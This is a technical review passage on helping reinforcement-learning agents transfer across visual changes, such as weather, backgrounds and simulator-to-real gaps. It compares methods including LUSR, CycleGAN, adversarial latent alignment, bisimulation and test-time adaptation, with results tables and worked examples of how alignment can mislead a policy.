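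Two observations support the argument about unused inputs. First, Xing and colleagues tested the agents after every million steps of policy training. LUSR and CycleGAN transferred equally well throughout, while DARLA and the ordinary autoencoder transferred worse as training went on, even though the policy was improving at the original game. The second is CURL's failure. CURL trains its encoder to tell images apart, and the domain is an easy way to do that, so its codes clustered by domain.

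### CARLA

The other test used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The agent had to follow a curving road without colliding or leaving its lane. It trained in the late evening and then drove at noon and in hard rain. Because CARLA runs slowly, policy training lasted only 50,000 steps.

| Method | Evening (source) | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 1,125 | 1,176 | 1,270 |
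| DARLA | 842 | 194 | 188 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1,114 | 674 | 846 |
| CURL | 1,112 | 44 | 74 |
| CycleGAN | 334 | 334 | 333 |

These figures are much weaker evidence than the CarRacing ones. Xing and colleagues trained three models per method, picked the best, and ran it for ten episodes in each condition. LUSR's higher score in the rain is more likely due to variation across ten episodes than to rain making driving easier. CycleGAN kept its whole score in both targets, so its low scores reflect slow learning rather than poor transfer. It never learned to drive well because 50,000 steps are few for a policy that works from pixels. The large gaps between conditions are harder to dismiss as chance. For example, CURL drove as well as LUSR in the evening, but its noon episodes ended after 42 steps on average, about four seconds of driving.

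With the ordinary autoencoder, the car instead slowed down so much at noon that an average episode lasted 744 steps, close to the limit of 800. DARLA did worse than the ordinary autoencoder here, although its better settings beat it on some of the CarRacing changes. Xing and colleagues suspect that a high β discards too much of a complicated image.

### Rain that makes the road slippery

LUSR succeeded in hard rain that changed only the camera image. If rain also reduces grip, as it does on real roads, g no longer contains everything relevant to driving.

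Suppose rain lowers the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour locks its wheels (action a) 15 metres from an obstacle. The general code g is the same in wet and dry weather, because the speed, the distance and the road are the same. But the car stops nearly 3 metres short of the obstacle on the dry road and hits it at about 24 kilometres an hour on the wet one. The same g and a lead to different outcomes, so a single P(g′ | g, a) no longer describes both domains.

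This problem would not show up in the encoder's training losses, because both compare images or their codes without using actions, next states or rewards.

Giving d back to the policy would not be enough, because a policy trained only on dry roads has never had to use it. One fix is to compute the code from a sequence of observations and actions, so that it can reflect how the car responds. *BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) does this for robots whose simulator differs from reality in both images and physics. The method records a robot's observations, actions and rewards in the target domain. It then starts the simulator in the same visible configuration and replays the same actions, which pairs each recorded sequence with a simulated one. A shared encoder maps each sequence to a code, and is trained to give similar codes to histories that lead to similar rewards and similar next codes (a criterion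 known as bisimulation).

The encoder learns to predict the target domain's reward from both sequences in a pair, and the policy then trains in the simulator on those predicted rewards. If braking at 15 metres caused a crash on the real wet road, the simulated car should receive a low predicted reward for it, even though it stopped in time in the simulator. Deng and Hanna report successful transfer in simulated navigation and on a physical robot, in cases where less direct methods of handling images and physics failed. The policy needs no training in the target domain, but the encoder needs target transitions with rewards, which are much harder to collect than LUSR's photographs. The target recordings must also include the dangerous actions so that the encoder can learn to predict their rewards.

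### Inventing the target images

Images of the target domain may be unavailable if nobody knows what it will look like. Hearn and colleagues' USRA (unified state representation learning under data augmentation) keeps LUSR's two codes and both of its losses but creates the other domains artificially. It passes source images through a small filter with random weights, which distorts colours and textures but preserves shapes. Each filtered set then stands in for a target domain.

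USRA also keeps training the encoder while the policy learns, using a loss from SVEA, an earlier method for training value estimates on altered images. The loss calculates the usual target, r + γ max Q, from the unaltered next frame. The network adjusts its estimates for both the original current frame and an altered copy towards this target, so it learns to give both the same value. This shared target may be why further training helped USRA when it had harmed DARLA's A3C agent.

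The test used Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk forward and the maximum return is 1,000. Some test versions change colours, and others play videos behind the figure. Hearn and colleagues report the best policy from each method.

| Version of Walker | USRA | SVEA | LUSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 949 | 892 | 374 |
| Easy colours | 949 | 888 | 273 |
| Hard colours | 948 | 871 | 150 |
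| Easy video | 862 | 703 | 165 |
| Hard video | 245 | 202 | 43 |

LUSR's main failure is in the training row, so its column is weak evidence against the CarRacing result. An agent that scores 374 has not learned to walk properly, so there was little skill to transfer. Hearn and colleagues blame the frozen encoder, which was trained on images from a random policy. A walker that moves at random mostly falls over, so few of those images showed it upright and striding. In CarRacing, a random policy presumably still produces plenty of images of the road. A moving video adds another problem because it changes from frame to frame, which a swapped domain code cannot represent.

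The comparison with SVEA is fairer, since both agents learned the task. USRA scored about 9 per cent higher than SVEA on hard colours and 21 per cent higher on hard video, but it kept only a quarter of its training score on hard video. All of these results come from a single task.

### Splitting content from style

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, present a close relative of LUSR that also needs no target images. Their encoder, T2RD, gives each frame a content code c and a style code s, and an altered copy of the frame a content code c′. The alteration is either a random filter or a blend with an unrelated photograph. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

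- ‖ c′ − c ‖², so that altering the frame does not alter its content code;
- ‖ z − D(c′, s) ‖², where a decoder D must rebuild the original frame's latent vector z from the altered copy's content and the original's style;
- ‖ F(c′, a) − c_next ‖², where a model F must predict the next frame's content code from the current content and the action a.

LUSR swaps codes between two different scenes in the same weather, whereas T2RD swaps them between two versions of the same scene, so it does not need to know which domain an image belongs to. The content of an image can include details that do not help to control the agent, such as a walker's shadow. LUSR does not address this, but T2RD's third error does. Wang and colleagues hope that predicting the effects of actions will focus the content code on what the agent can influence or needs to anticipate. The reward also shapes the code, because the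 encoder keeps learning with the policy.

They tested T2RD on five control tasks, in three kinds of changed environment, and it had the highest average in 9 of the 15 cases. These are the returns with hard video backgrounds, over five training runs each:

| Task | SVEA | PIE-G | SGQN | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 385 | 600 | 739 | 444 |
| Walker, standing | 834 | 852 | 851 | 895 |
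| Catching a ball in a cup | 403 | 786 | 782 | 616 |
| Spinning an object | 335 | 762 | 822 | 833 |
| Swinging up a pole | 393 | 401 | 544 | 725 |

SGQN learns a mask that hides pixels with little influence on the value estimate, and PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. T2RD was clearly ahead in only one of the five tasks, swinging up the pole, and clearly behind in two. Its training may also have resembled the test conditions, because blending frames with photographs of places is similar to playing videos behind the agent.

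Scores like these can't be compared between papers, even on the same benchmark. On the walking task with hard colours, SVEA scored 871 in Hearn and colleagues' experiment and 749 in Wang and colleagues'. With hard video, it scored 202 and 385 respectively. USRA's 948 on hard colours therefore can't be compared with T2RD's 849.

Explicit separation has also been tested on real robots. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) combines a disentangled latent representation with a model of how it changes over time. The paper reports that this method outperforms standard reinforcement learning and imitation methods in simulation and on hardware, without using image augmentation or domain randomisation. It is still unknown how the method would perform with much larger models and datasets.

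### Encoders trained on ordinary photographs

PIE-G's strong results on two tasks suggest that shared codes can also come from pretraining. An encoder trained on millions of photographs, which show bends, tables and lorries in many kinds of light, may give two views of the same scene similar codes without being trained on either domain.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences. They replaced its image encoder with DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, or CLIP, pretrained on 400 million. In CARLA, the agents learned to drive on a motorway in clear daylight and then drove in fog, rain and darkness. The original agent, whose encoder was trained from scratch, lost 79 per cent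 of its return in moderately bad conditions and 87 per cent in severe ones. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the losses were 6 and 33 per cent. Neither agent had any CARLA data from these conditions, so this is domain generalisation for the policy, although DINOv2's pretraining images very likely included fog and rain.

When a robot arm had to pick up new objects from slightly different positions on a table, returns fell by only 4.7 per cent on average, and the agent trained from scratch did best. Schneider and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from pretrained encoders in this kind of agent, and Jones and colleagues reproduced that result before changing the texture of the table. With the new texture, the agent trained from scratch did worse than random behaviour, while the best pretrained agent's returns fell by 28 per cent. Each encoder had only three training runs, but these differences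 are large.

A more controlled experiment suggests which visual changes lower an agent's success rate. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in five simulated houses. They then changed surfaces, lighting, sky, furniture and clutter, and checked that the floor plan, starting points and goal position stayed the same. The table gives the share of successful episodes, averaged over five training runs in each house. I-JEPA, MAE and DINOv2 are frozen pretrained encoders.

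| Agent | Training house | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO with augmented images | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 more than doubled PPO's success in the changed houses, while MAE did no better than an encoder trained from scratch. So pretraining an encoder does not guarantee a shared representation. MAE may not have helped because it learns by filling in the missing pixels of an image, which requires it to encode colours and textures, as the variational autoencoder does.

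New walls, floors and ceilings caused most of the drop in success. These changes alone reduced the average across the eight agents from 0.94 to 0.66, whereas clutter made no difference. The amount of visual change did not reliably predict its effect. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the image's overall colours by only about one level on a scale of 255, yet PPO's success fell from 0.94 to 0.58, apparently because it had learned to recognise one particular bed. New lighting shifted the colours by about five levels without reducing success. Results also varied considerably between houses, and in one of them no agent succeeded more than half the time after the full change.

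Even DINOv2 keeps some information about surfaces, which seems a good reason to train it further for the task. When Jones and colleagues retrained the whole encoder, however, it lost most of its ability to classify ordinary photographs, and the agent failed under the severe changes. Retraining only the last quarter of the layers gave the best results under the hardest change in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, which used DINOv2 in the driving task, the frozen encoder did best.

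*Cleanly-DINO* (2026) leaves DINOv2 unchanged and fits a small estimator on top of it to produce maps of the features that matter for a robot's task. In the training scene, policies using these maps and policies using the raw DINOv2 features both succeeded in about 81 to 82 per cent of attempts. After changes in appearance, the success rate fell about twice as much on average for the policies using raw features.

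## How can a trained policy be fitted to new observations, and when does alignment mislead it?

LUSR and DARLA train an encoder first and then train the policy on its output. Engineers often already have a policy that works in the source domain and need to use it after moving the camera or switching from a simulator to a real robot. Because a policy π(a | z) depends only on the latent vector z, they can keep the policy fixed and change how z is produced. They can redraw each target image in the source style, retrain the encoder, translate the output of a different encoder, or let the encoder keep learning while the agent operates.

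Each repair has to give a rainy left-hand bend the code that the policy associates with left-hand bends. Without paired images, the training data do not show which code that is, so a repair can produce codes that resemble those the policy was trained on but belong to the wrong situations.

### Redrawing the image

Gamrian and Goldberg restored their Breakout agent's performance by translating each altered frame back into the original style. Such translators are usually trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator does little better than chance. But when a rainy road is translated into a sunny one, the discriminator will accept any realistic sunny road, even if it is a different road from the one in the rainy frame.

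CycleGAN reduces this problem by training two translators at once. Let A redraw target frames in the source style and B redraw source frames in the target style. Besides fooling a discriminator in each domain, the translators have to undo each other's work, which a common form of the loss measures as

L_cycle = E ‖ B(A(y)) − y ‖² + E ‖ A(B(x)) − x ‖²,

where x is a source frame and y a target frame. If A replaced the road with a different one, B could not recover the original. This training needs a set of images from each domain, with no pairs, actions or rewards.

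The cycle loss does not rule out some serious mistakes. Suppose A turns rain into sunshine but also flips the image left to right, and B flips it back. The policy then receives mirrored images and steers the wrong way at every bend. The cycle loss is still zero, and the discriminators cannot detect the flip because a mirrored road looks like an ordinary road.

*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by requiring translation to preserve the values of actions. For a simulated frame x and an action a, it compares three estimates of the return: Q_sim(x, a) for the original, Q_real(B(x), a) for the realistic version, and Q_sim(A(B(x)), a) for the version translated back. An extra loss sums the squared differences between these estimates, and does the same for each real frame. If B mirrored the scene, a reach to the left might succeed in the original and miss in the mirrored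 version, so the estimates would differ. The real grasping records help here because they include rewards, from which Q_real learns what the actions do in unmirrored images.

Rao and colleagues tested the method on robot arms picking unfamiliar objects out of a bin. Each translator trained on 580,000 real grasping episodes and converted simulator images into realistic ones, which were then used to train a new grasping policy. The table gives success rates on the real robots. Rao and colleagues took the first two figures from earlier work.

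| Training images | Successful grasps (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 21 |
| Simulator with randomised appearance | 37 |
| Redrawn by a plain GAN | 29 |
| Redrawn by CycleGAN | 61 |
| Redrawn by GraspGAN | 63 |
| Redrawn by RL-CycleGAN | 70 |

The plain GAN sometimes deleted objects or added new ones, which explains why it did worse than randomisation. GraspGAN must also reproduce the outlines of the arm, the objects and the bin, which prevents these errors, but somebody has to design this safeguard for each task. RL-CycleGAN needs no such outlines. It leads CycleGAN by 9 points, but part of that lead may come from the real rewards, which CycleGAN does not use.

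The benefit was greater when the grasping policy could also learn from the real episodes. Trained on 5,000 real episodes without a simulator, it succeeded in 15 per cent of grasps. Adding simulated episodes with images translated by RL-CycleGAN raised this to 75 per cent. With all 580,000 real episodes, the same addition raised success from 87 to 94 per cent, so translation helped more when real data were scarce.

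RL-CycleGAN redraws simulated images as real ones, so it requires a new policy. Translating real images into simulated ones keeps the old policy but adds a network that must process every camera frame while the robot works. Rao and colleagues warn that this can be too slow when the translator is much larger than the policy. An earlier method of this kind, RCAN, learned to turn randomised simulator images into one standard simulator style. It reached 70 per cent on the same grasping task without any real images, though its designers had to choose what to randomise and what the standard scene should contain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Assembly with Visual Inputs* (2022) uses CycleGAN to give a real camera's images the simulator's style, and reports that a policy trained in simulation could then insert a real peg into a hole. A separate force-control method dealt with the physical differences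 between simulation and reality, which redrawing single images cannot correct.

### Training an encoder to fool a classifier

A policy has no use for a detailed picture, so it may be simpler to align the latent vectors directly. Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, do this for an agent that has already finished training. Their method, ILA, freezes the policy and adjusts only the encoder f:

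1. In the source domain, let the agent act at random and store its latent vectors and actions.
2. In the target domain, let it act at random again and record images and actions.
3. Train a discriminator D to tell stored source vectors from encoded target images.
4. Adjust f so that D fails.

In symbols, the two networks compete over

L_adv = E[ D(z_source) ] + E[ 1 − D( f(o_target) ) ],

which D tries to raise and f tries to lower. Nobody has to pair the images or supply rewards. In the terms used earlier, this is domain adaptation with unrewarded target transitions. ILA also checks the codes against the dynamics, in a way that becomes important below.

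Yoneda and colleagues tested ILA on simulated control tasks with changed colours, backgrounds and camera positions, and on a physical robot whose policy was trained in simulation. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), a later account of the method, reports that ILA's advantage over data augmentation grew as the target looked less like the source. It also says that latent alignment still needs better techniques than the adversarial one.

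### Straight roads and bends

Adversarial alignment can leave individual frames with the wrong codes, because the discriminator D detects only differences in how often each code occurs in the source and target domains.

Suppose every frame shows either a straight road or a bend, and the encoder gives these the codes 0 and 1. In the source domain, 80 per cent of frames show a straight road. In the target domain, a hillier region, only 50 per cent do. Even if the encoder codes every frame correctly, D can still distinguish the domains better than chance by guessing "source" for 0 and "target" for 1. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, D is right 65 per cent of the time.

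To reduce D to guessing, the encoder must assign 80 per cent of target frames code 0, the code for a straight road. Only 50 per cent of target frames show a straight road, so at least 30 per cent of all target frames show a bend but receive code 0. The car therefore drives straight on at three bends out of five. The encoder coded these bends correctly until the last stretch of training, when exact alignment introduced the errors.

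Changing the codes in the source domain as well would not help. After exact alignment, any rule for recognising bends labels the same share q of frames as bends in both domains. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.2| in the source and |q − 0.5| in the target, and these sum to at least 0.3 for any q.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers with two labels:

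ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(codes) )².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, and d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the codes do. For the straight roads and bends, d_JS(labels) is about 0.27, so perfect alignment gives a bound of about 0.04, far below the 0.3 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. It is useful for showing the direction of the effect, which is that bringing the codes closer together raises the minimum error when the labels have different frequencies in the two domains.

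Alignment can mislead even when label frequencies match across domains, as a well-known example shows. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The other inputs have label 0, so both labels are equally common in each domain. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain.

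Now suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The alignment is perfect, because both sets of codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But codes above ½ have label 1 in the source domain and label 0 in the target domain. Whatever a classifier answers for a code, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two domains always add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target input wrong. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the encoder has reduced the divergence to zero but raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1.

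The mirrored road is an image-based version of the same example. If left and right bends are equally common, an encoder can swap their codes without changing how often each code occurs overall.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for this effect in practice by adapting classifiers between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits. They used a domain-adversarial network, which trains its features against a discriminator much as ILA does. In four adaptations, accuracy on the target digits rose for fewer than ten training iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. Digit frequencies differed across the three collections, as the theory requires. These differences may not have caused the whole decline, since prolonged training can harm performance on new data for other reasons. Still, the results show that a falling source error and better-matched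 codes are poor signals for when to stop training.

Other work on classifiers reaches similar conclusions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the usual alignment objective fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ between domains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives cases where domains only partly overlap and training on source data alone beats alignment. For example, if the target were a hilly region with tunnels and the source had none, exact alignment would force each tunnel into a code for something else.

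For an agent, these frequencies also depend on how it drives, which ILA partly addresses by using random actions. If the two domains have the same dynamics and starting positions, the same random policy visits each state as often in one domain as in the other, so the frequencies match. But a robot that moves at random may seldom reach the states that a skilled policy needs, as the Walker experiment with LUSR suggested.

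### Checking the codes against the dynamics

ILA's second loss tests whether target codes behave like source codes over time. Before adapting the encoder, Yoneda and colleagues train two networks on the stored source data. The forward model C_fwd predicts the next latent vector from the current one and the action, and the inverse model C_inv works out which action connects two consecutive vectors. They then freeze both models and adjust the encoder to reduce

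L_dyn = ‖ C_fwd(z, a) − z′ ‖² + ‖ C_inv(z, z′) − a ‖²

on target transitions, where z and z′ encode consecutive target images. The encoder minimises this together with L_adv.

Suppose the encoder has swapped the codes for left-hand and right-hand bends. The car steers left at a left-hand bend and stays in its lane. The forward model receives the code for a right-hand bend along with the action "steer left", and predicts that the car will leave the road. The prediction is wrong, so the loss rises and pushes the encoder away from the swap. In the 80/20 case the same loss penalises coding a bend as a straight road, although L_adv still pushes the encoder towards it.

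This check relies on the two domains having the same dynamics. If the target road is also icy, even correct codes produce prediction errors. The encoder may then lower the loss by encoding the scene incorrectly, for example with a speed below the true one.

Alignment based on frequencies and transitions also cannot separate situations that differ only in reward. DARLA's agent had to collect cans and avoid hats. If both objects stand still and disappear when touched, an encoder could swap their codes and still match every frequency and predict every transition correctly, but the policy would then collect hats instead of cans.

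### Supplying the pairs

Paired frames remove much of this ambiguity. If two images are known to show the same place on the track, training can require them to have the same code. Two related methods use such pairs, called anchors, to connect separately trained agents.

A policy trained on one encoder's output may not work with another's, even if the two encoders hold the same information. Suppose one encoder represents a straight road as (1, 0) and a sharp left bend as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the first set rotated by 90 degrees. A policy trained on the first encoder would treat the second encoder's straight road as a sharp left bend.

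Relative representations avoid the problem by describing each code through its similarity to the anchors. For anchor codes z₁ to z_K, the new representation of z is the list

( cos(z, z₁), …, cos(z, z_K) ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating every vector leaves all these angles unchanged. *R3L* (2024) brings the idea to reinforcement learning, where the policy has to train on the relative codes from the start.

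Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, instead translate between finished agents. Their method, SAPS, fits a matrix R and a vector b so that, for each pair of anchor codes u and v,

R u + b ≈ v.

In the example above, R is the rotation by 90 degrees and b is zero. Fitting the transformation takes a standard matrix calculation instead of neural network training. The new agent consists of the first agent's encoder, this transformation, and the second agent's controller, the part of the network that turns codes into actions.

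Ricciardi and colleagues obtain anchors in CarRacing by replaying one sequence of actions in two versions of the game with the same random seed, or by recolouring the images directly. They then connect encoders trained on various backgrounds to controllers from other agents. The table gives average scores with a controller trained on a green background.

| Source of the encoder | Connected directly | Relative codes | SAPS |
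|---|---|---|---|
| Green background, another training run | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red background | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Blue background | 137 | 791 | 839 |
| More distant camera | 152 | 527 | 714 |

The top row shows that one agent's encoder is incompatible with another's controller even when the agents trained on the same background and differ only in random seed. A simple transformation corrects most of this incompatibility. With a controller trained to drive slowly and an encoder from the red version, SAPS scored 824 and relative codes scored 476, although the slow-driving scores varied widely between runs.

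Results were much worse in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. Agents trained normally scored 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one. The SAPS combinations averaged between 8 and 52 with gravity unchanged, and below −200 with a controller trained for weaker gravity. But matched frames had very similar codes in both games, with average cosines of 0.92 or more after alignment, so high similarity is weak evidence that a policy will work. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that slight errors in the codes are enough to make a landing fail, whereas a car can correct its steering on the next frame.

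Their term "zero-shot" means that the new combination receives no further training, but the target's appearance is not new, because the encoder comes from an agent that trained with rewards in that appearance. Recombination saves training because seven agents, one for each of four backgrounds on the standard task and one for each of three further tasks on the green background, can supply parts for all 16 combinations.

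The anchors are harder to obtain. Replaying actions works only if the environment is deterministic and can restart from an identical state, which is impossible on most real roads. Recolouring requires an engineer to know the exact visual change. An affine transformation may also be too simple if the two agents have learned to represent different things.

### Approximate pairs from robot demonstrations

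When exact pairs are unavailable, a robot's timing and posture can suggest which frames belong together. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses these cues to combine many simulated demonstrations with a few real ones. It trains a policy by imitation on both domains together rather than adapting an existing policy, but its treatment of mismatched frequencies applies more widely.

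The method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections. Let Π_ij be the amount of simulated frame i matched to real frame j, and let the cost of that match be

C_ij = α₁ · (distance between their latent vectors) + α₂ · (distance between the robot's postures).

Standard optimal transport has to match every frame completely. Applied to the straight roads and bends, it would have to match three out of five of the target's bends with straight roads, however much that cost. Cheng and colleagues use an unbalanced version that minimises

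Σ Π_ij C_ij + τ · (penalty for frames left unmatched or matched too heavily),

along with a smoothing term that speeds up the calculation. If τ is small enough, leaving those bends without a partner costs less than matching them wrongly. The encoder then learns to bring only the matched frames together.

A small, random training batch may also mismatch stages of a task, with simulated frames of a robot reaching for a cup and real frames of it putting the cup down. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues compare the sequences of postures in whole demonstrations, allowing for differences in speed. They then use the similarities to fill each batch with simulated and real frames from corresponding stages.

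They report improvements of up to 30 per cent in real-world success, including success in situations that only the simulated demonstrations covered. They assume that similar postures usually indicate similar situations, and that differences in physics matter less than differences in appearance. Both assumptions are plausible for the slow pick-and-place tasks they studied. A car's speed and steering angle would be much weaker evidence of whether a pedestrian was crossing ahead.

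### Grouping states by what follows from them

Neither posture nor predictable motion would tell DARLA's agent that it had exchanged cans and hats. Bisimulation, the criterion that BIFROST uses, would reveal the exchange because it also compares rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves bisimilar. For a fixed sequence of actions in a predictable world, the corresponding distance is

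d(s₁, s₂) = | r₁ − r₂ | + γ · d(s₁′, s₂′),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and s₁′ and s₂′ the next states. When outcomes are random, a distance between probability distributions replaces the last term.

A sunny and a rainy view of the same bend should share a code if rain changes only the image, because every action then has the same consequences in both and the distance between them is zero. If rain also reduces grip, a car that brakes 15 metres from an obstacle stops on the dry road but crashes about 15 steps later on the wet one. With γ = 0.99 and a crash penalty of 100 points, the crash alone adds about 86 to the distance. The encoder should then give the two views different codes, which LUSR does not train its encoder to do. The distance does not depend on how often each state occurs, so it does not cause the 80/20 problem.

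Deep Bisimulation for Control, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), trains an encoder so that the distance between two codes approximates a distance of this kind. Ricciardi and colleagues place it among the methods that ignore irrelevant visual features. The method compares what happens under the current policy instead of under every action, which makes the calculation practical. In theory, this shortcut can treat situations that need different actions as equivalent. For example, a car that handles left and right bends equally well earns the same rewards in both, so the measure does not separate them even though they require opposite steering. The rest of the agent's training has to preserve the distinction between them.

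Bisimulation also depends heavily on rewards. If an agent has never received one, every state looks equivalent. To align a new domain this way, a learner needs rewards from that domain or a reliable way to predict them. Deng and Hanna's BIFROST, for example, uses recordings from the target domain that include rewards. The groups of equivalent states are correct for only one reward function, so an encoder that has learned to ignore hard braking will be little use once the reward includes passenger comfort.

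### Letting the encoder learn on the job

All these methods gather target data before the policy goes to work. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, let the agent adapt from the images it receives as it acts. Their method, PAD, gives the network a second task that needs no rewards. For robot control, the task is to work out which action occurred between two consecutive images:

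L_self = ‖ a − I( f(o), f(o′) ) ‖²,

where o and o′ are the images, f is the encoder and I is an inverse dynamics model. In the source domain, the agent trains on its usual objective plus α · L_self, where α sets the weight of the extra task. In the target domain there is no reward, so only L_self remains. After each step, the agent makes one small adjustment to f and I, while the part that chooses actions stays fixed. The adjustments accumulate until the episode ends.

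Hansen and colleagues chose to predict actions instead of next codes because an encoder can make the next code trivial to predict by giving every image the same code. Such an encoder would do badly at predicting actions. ILA can use forward prediction because its forward model is frozen and its discriminator would detect that all the codes had become identical.

These returns come from simulated control tasks. The base agent uses SAC. The third column shows the same network as PAD but without updates during the test, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of adapting.

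| Test | SAC | SAC with randomised colours | Extra task, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, new colours | 414 | 594 | 406 | 468 |
| Catching a ball in a cup, new colours | 411 | 470 | 471 | 563 |
| Spinning an object, video background | 447 | 338 | 605 | 691 |
| Balancing a pole, video background | 693 | 766 | 691 | 687 |

For the spinning task, most of PAD's advantage over SAC comes from training with the extra task, and updates add less. Randomising the colours in training worked better for Walker, where the training colours overlapped with the test colours. Hansen and colleagues report that PAD improved generalisation in 31 of 36 environments across all their experiments.

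They also moved policies from a simulator to a real robot arm. With a patterned cloth on the table, which added visual distraction and friction, the arm pushed a cube to its target in 16 of 25 runs without updates and in 22 with them. In a simulated version with several physical changes at once, updates raised success from 48 to 76 per cent over 50 configurations. So adjusting only the encoder can sometimes help with a dynamics shift, although the experiment does not show how.

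The choice of extra task can decide whether adaptation helps or harms. In a first-person maze with new lighting, adaptation lowered the score from 239 to −460 when the extra task was to predict the agent's own actions, but raised it from −84 to 312 when the task was to recognise how far an image had been rotated. These averages have large standard errors, but the scores moved in the same directions in the mazes with new walls, floors and ceilings. Hansen and colleagues suggest that recognising rotation helps an agent learn the layout of a scene, which matters for navigation, while action prediction suits motor control.

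A low L_self does not guarantee that the encoder's output is useful to the policy. In the pushing task, the position of the target disc does not help to identify the robot's last action, so the encoder could gradually stop representing it while L_self continues to fall. Hansen and colleagues found no such deterioration in episodes ten times the usual length, where PAD still helped in six of seven tasks. They attribute this to the agent continuing a task it had already practised alongside the main one. The result is reassuring for these tasks, but an agent that adapts for months would need further tests.

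### Rewards estimated by another model

A reward signal during deployment would directly address the weakness of PAD, because it measures how well the policy performs its task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, obtain this signal from a second pretrained model. Their method, TT-VLA, adapts vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and produce robot movements. It goes further than the repairs above because it changes the policy itself.

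The second model, called VLAC, looks at the images so far and the instruction, and estimates how much of the task is complete, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward at step t is the change in that estimate:

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}.

The reward is the change in the estimate, and no person or sensor confirms it. If the gripper moves towards the plate and the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05. If the gripper then drifts away and the estimate falls to 0.38, the reward is −0.07.

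TT-VLA makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, and limits the size of each change as PPO does. Ordinary PPO also learns to predict future rewards, but a single episode contains too little data for that, so TT-VLA uses only each action's immediate reward. Of the update intervals tested, eight steps worked best. EVOLVE-VLA (2025) also uses estimated progress as a reward, but Liu and colleagues consider its optimisation method too slow for a robot that has to respond in real time.

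The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four existing models in simulated picking and placing, before and after adding TT-VLA.

| Model | New positions or movements | New appearance | New objects or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0 → 16.1 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 23.6 → 25.5 |
| OpenVLA | 36.4 → 39.8 | 39.8 → 41.9 | 38.6 → 41.5 |
| TraceVLA | 26.9 → 29.0 | 59.5 → 60.3 | 45.1 → 46.8 |
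| OpenVLA-RL | 81.5 → 84.2 | 78.3 → 80.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 |

The gains are small, between about 1 and 4 percentage points. Each task had 240 trials, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size on a single task, but all twelve averages rose. OpenVLA-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, scored far higher before adaptation than the other models did after it, so adapting during a single episode did not make up for weaker training beforehand. The paper also reports improvements on nine tasks with a real robot arm, at ten trials each.

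Whether adaptation helped depended on the source of the reward. On an unfamiliar table surface, OpenVLA succeeded in about 55 per cent of trials without adaptation and 57 per cent with TT-VLA. Two methods borrowed from language models, neither of which measures whether the robot is getting closer to its goal, lowered its success rate. Making the incoming data more predictable to the model reduced it to 52.5 per cent, and rewarding outputs that agreed with the majority of the model's own samples reduced it to 51.4 per cent.

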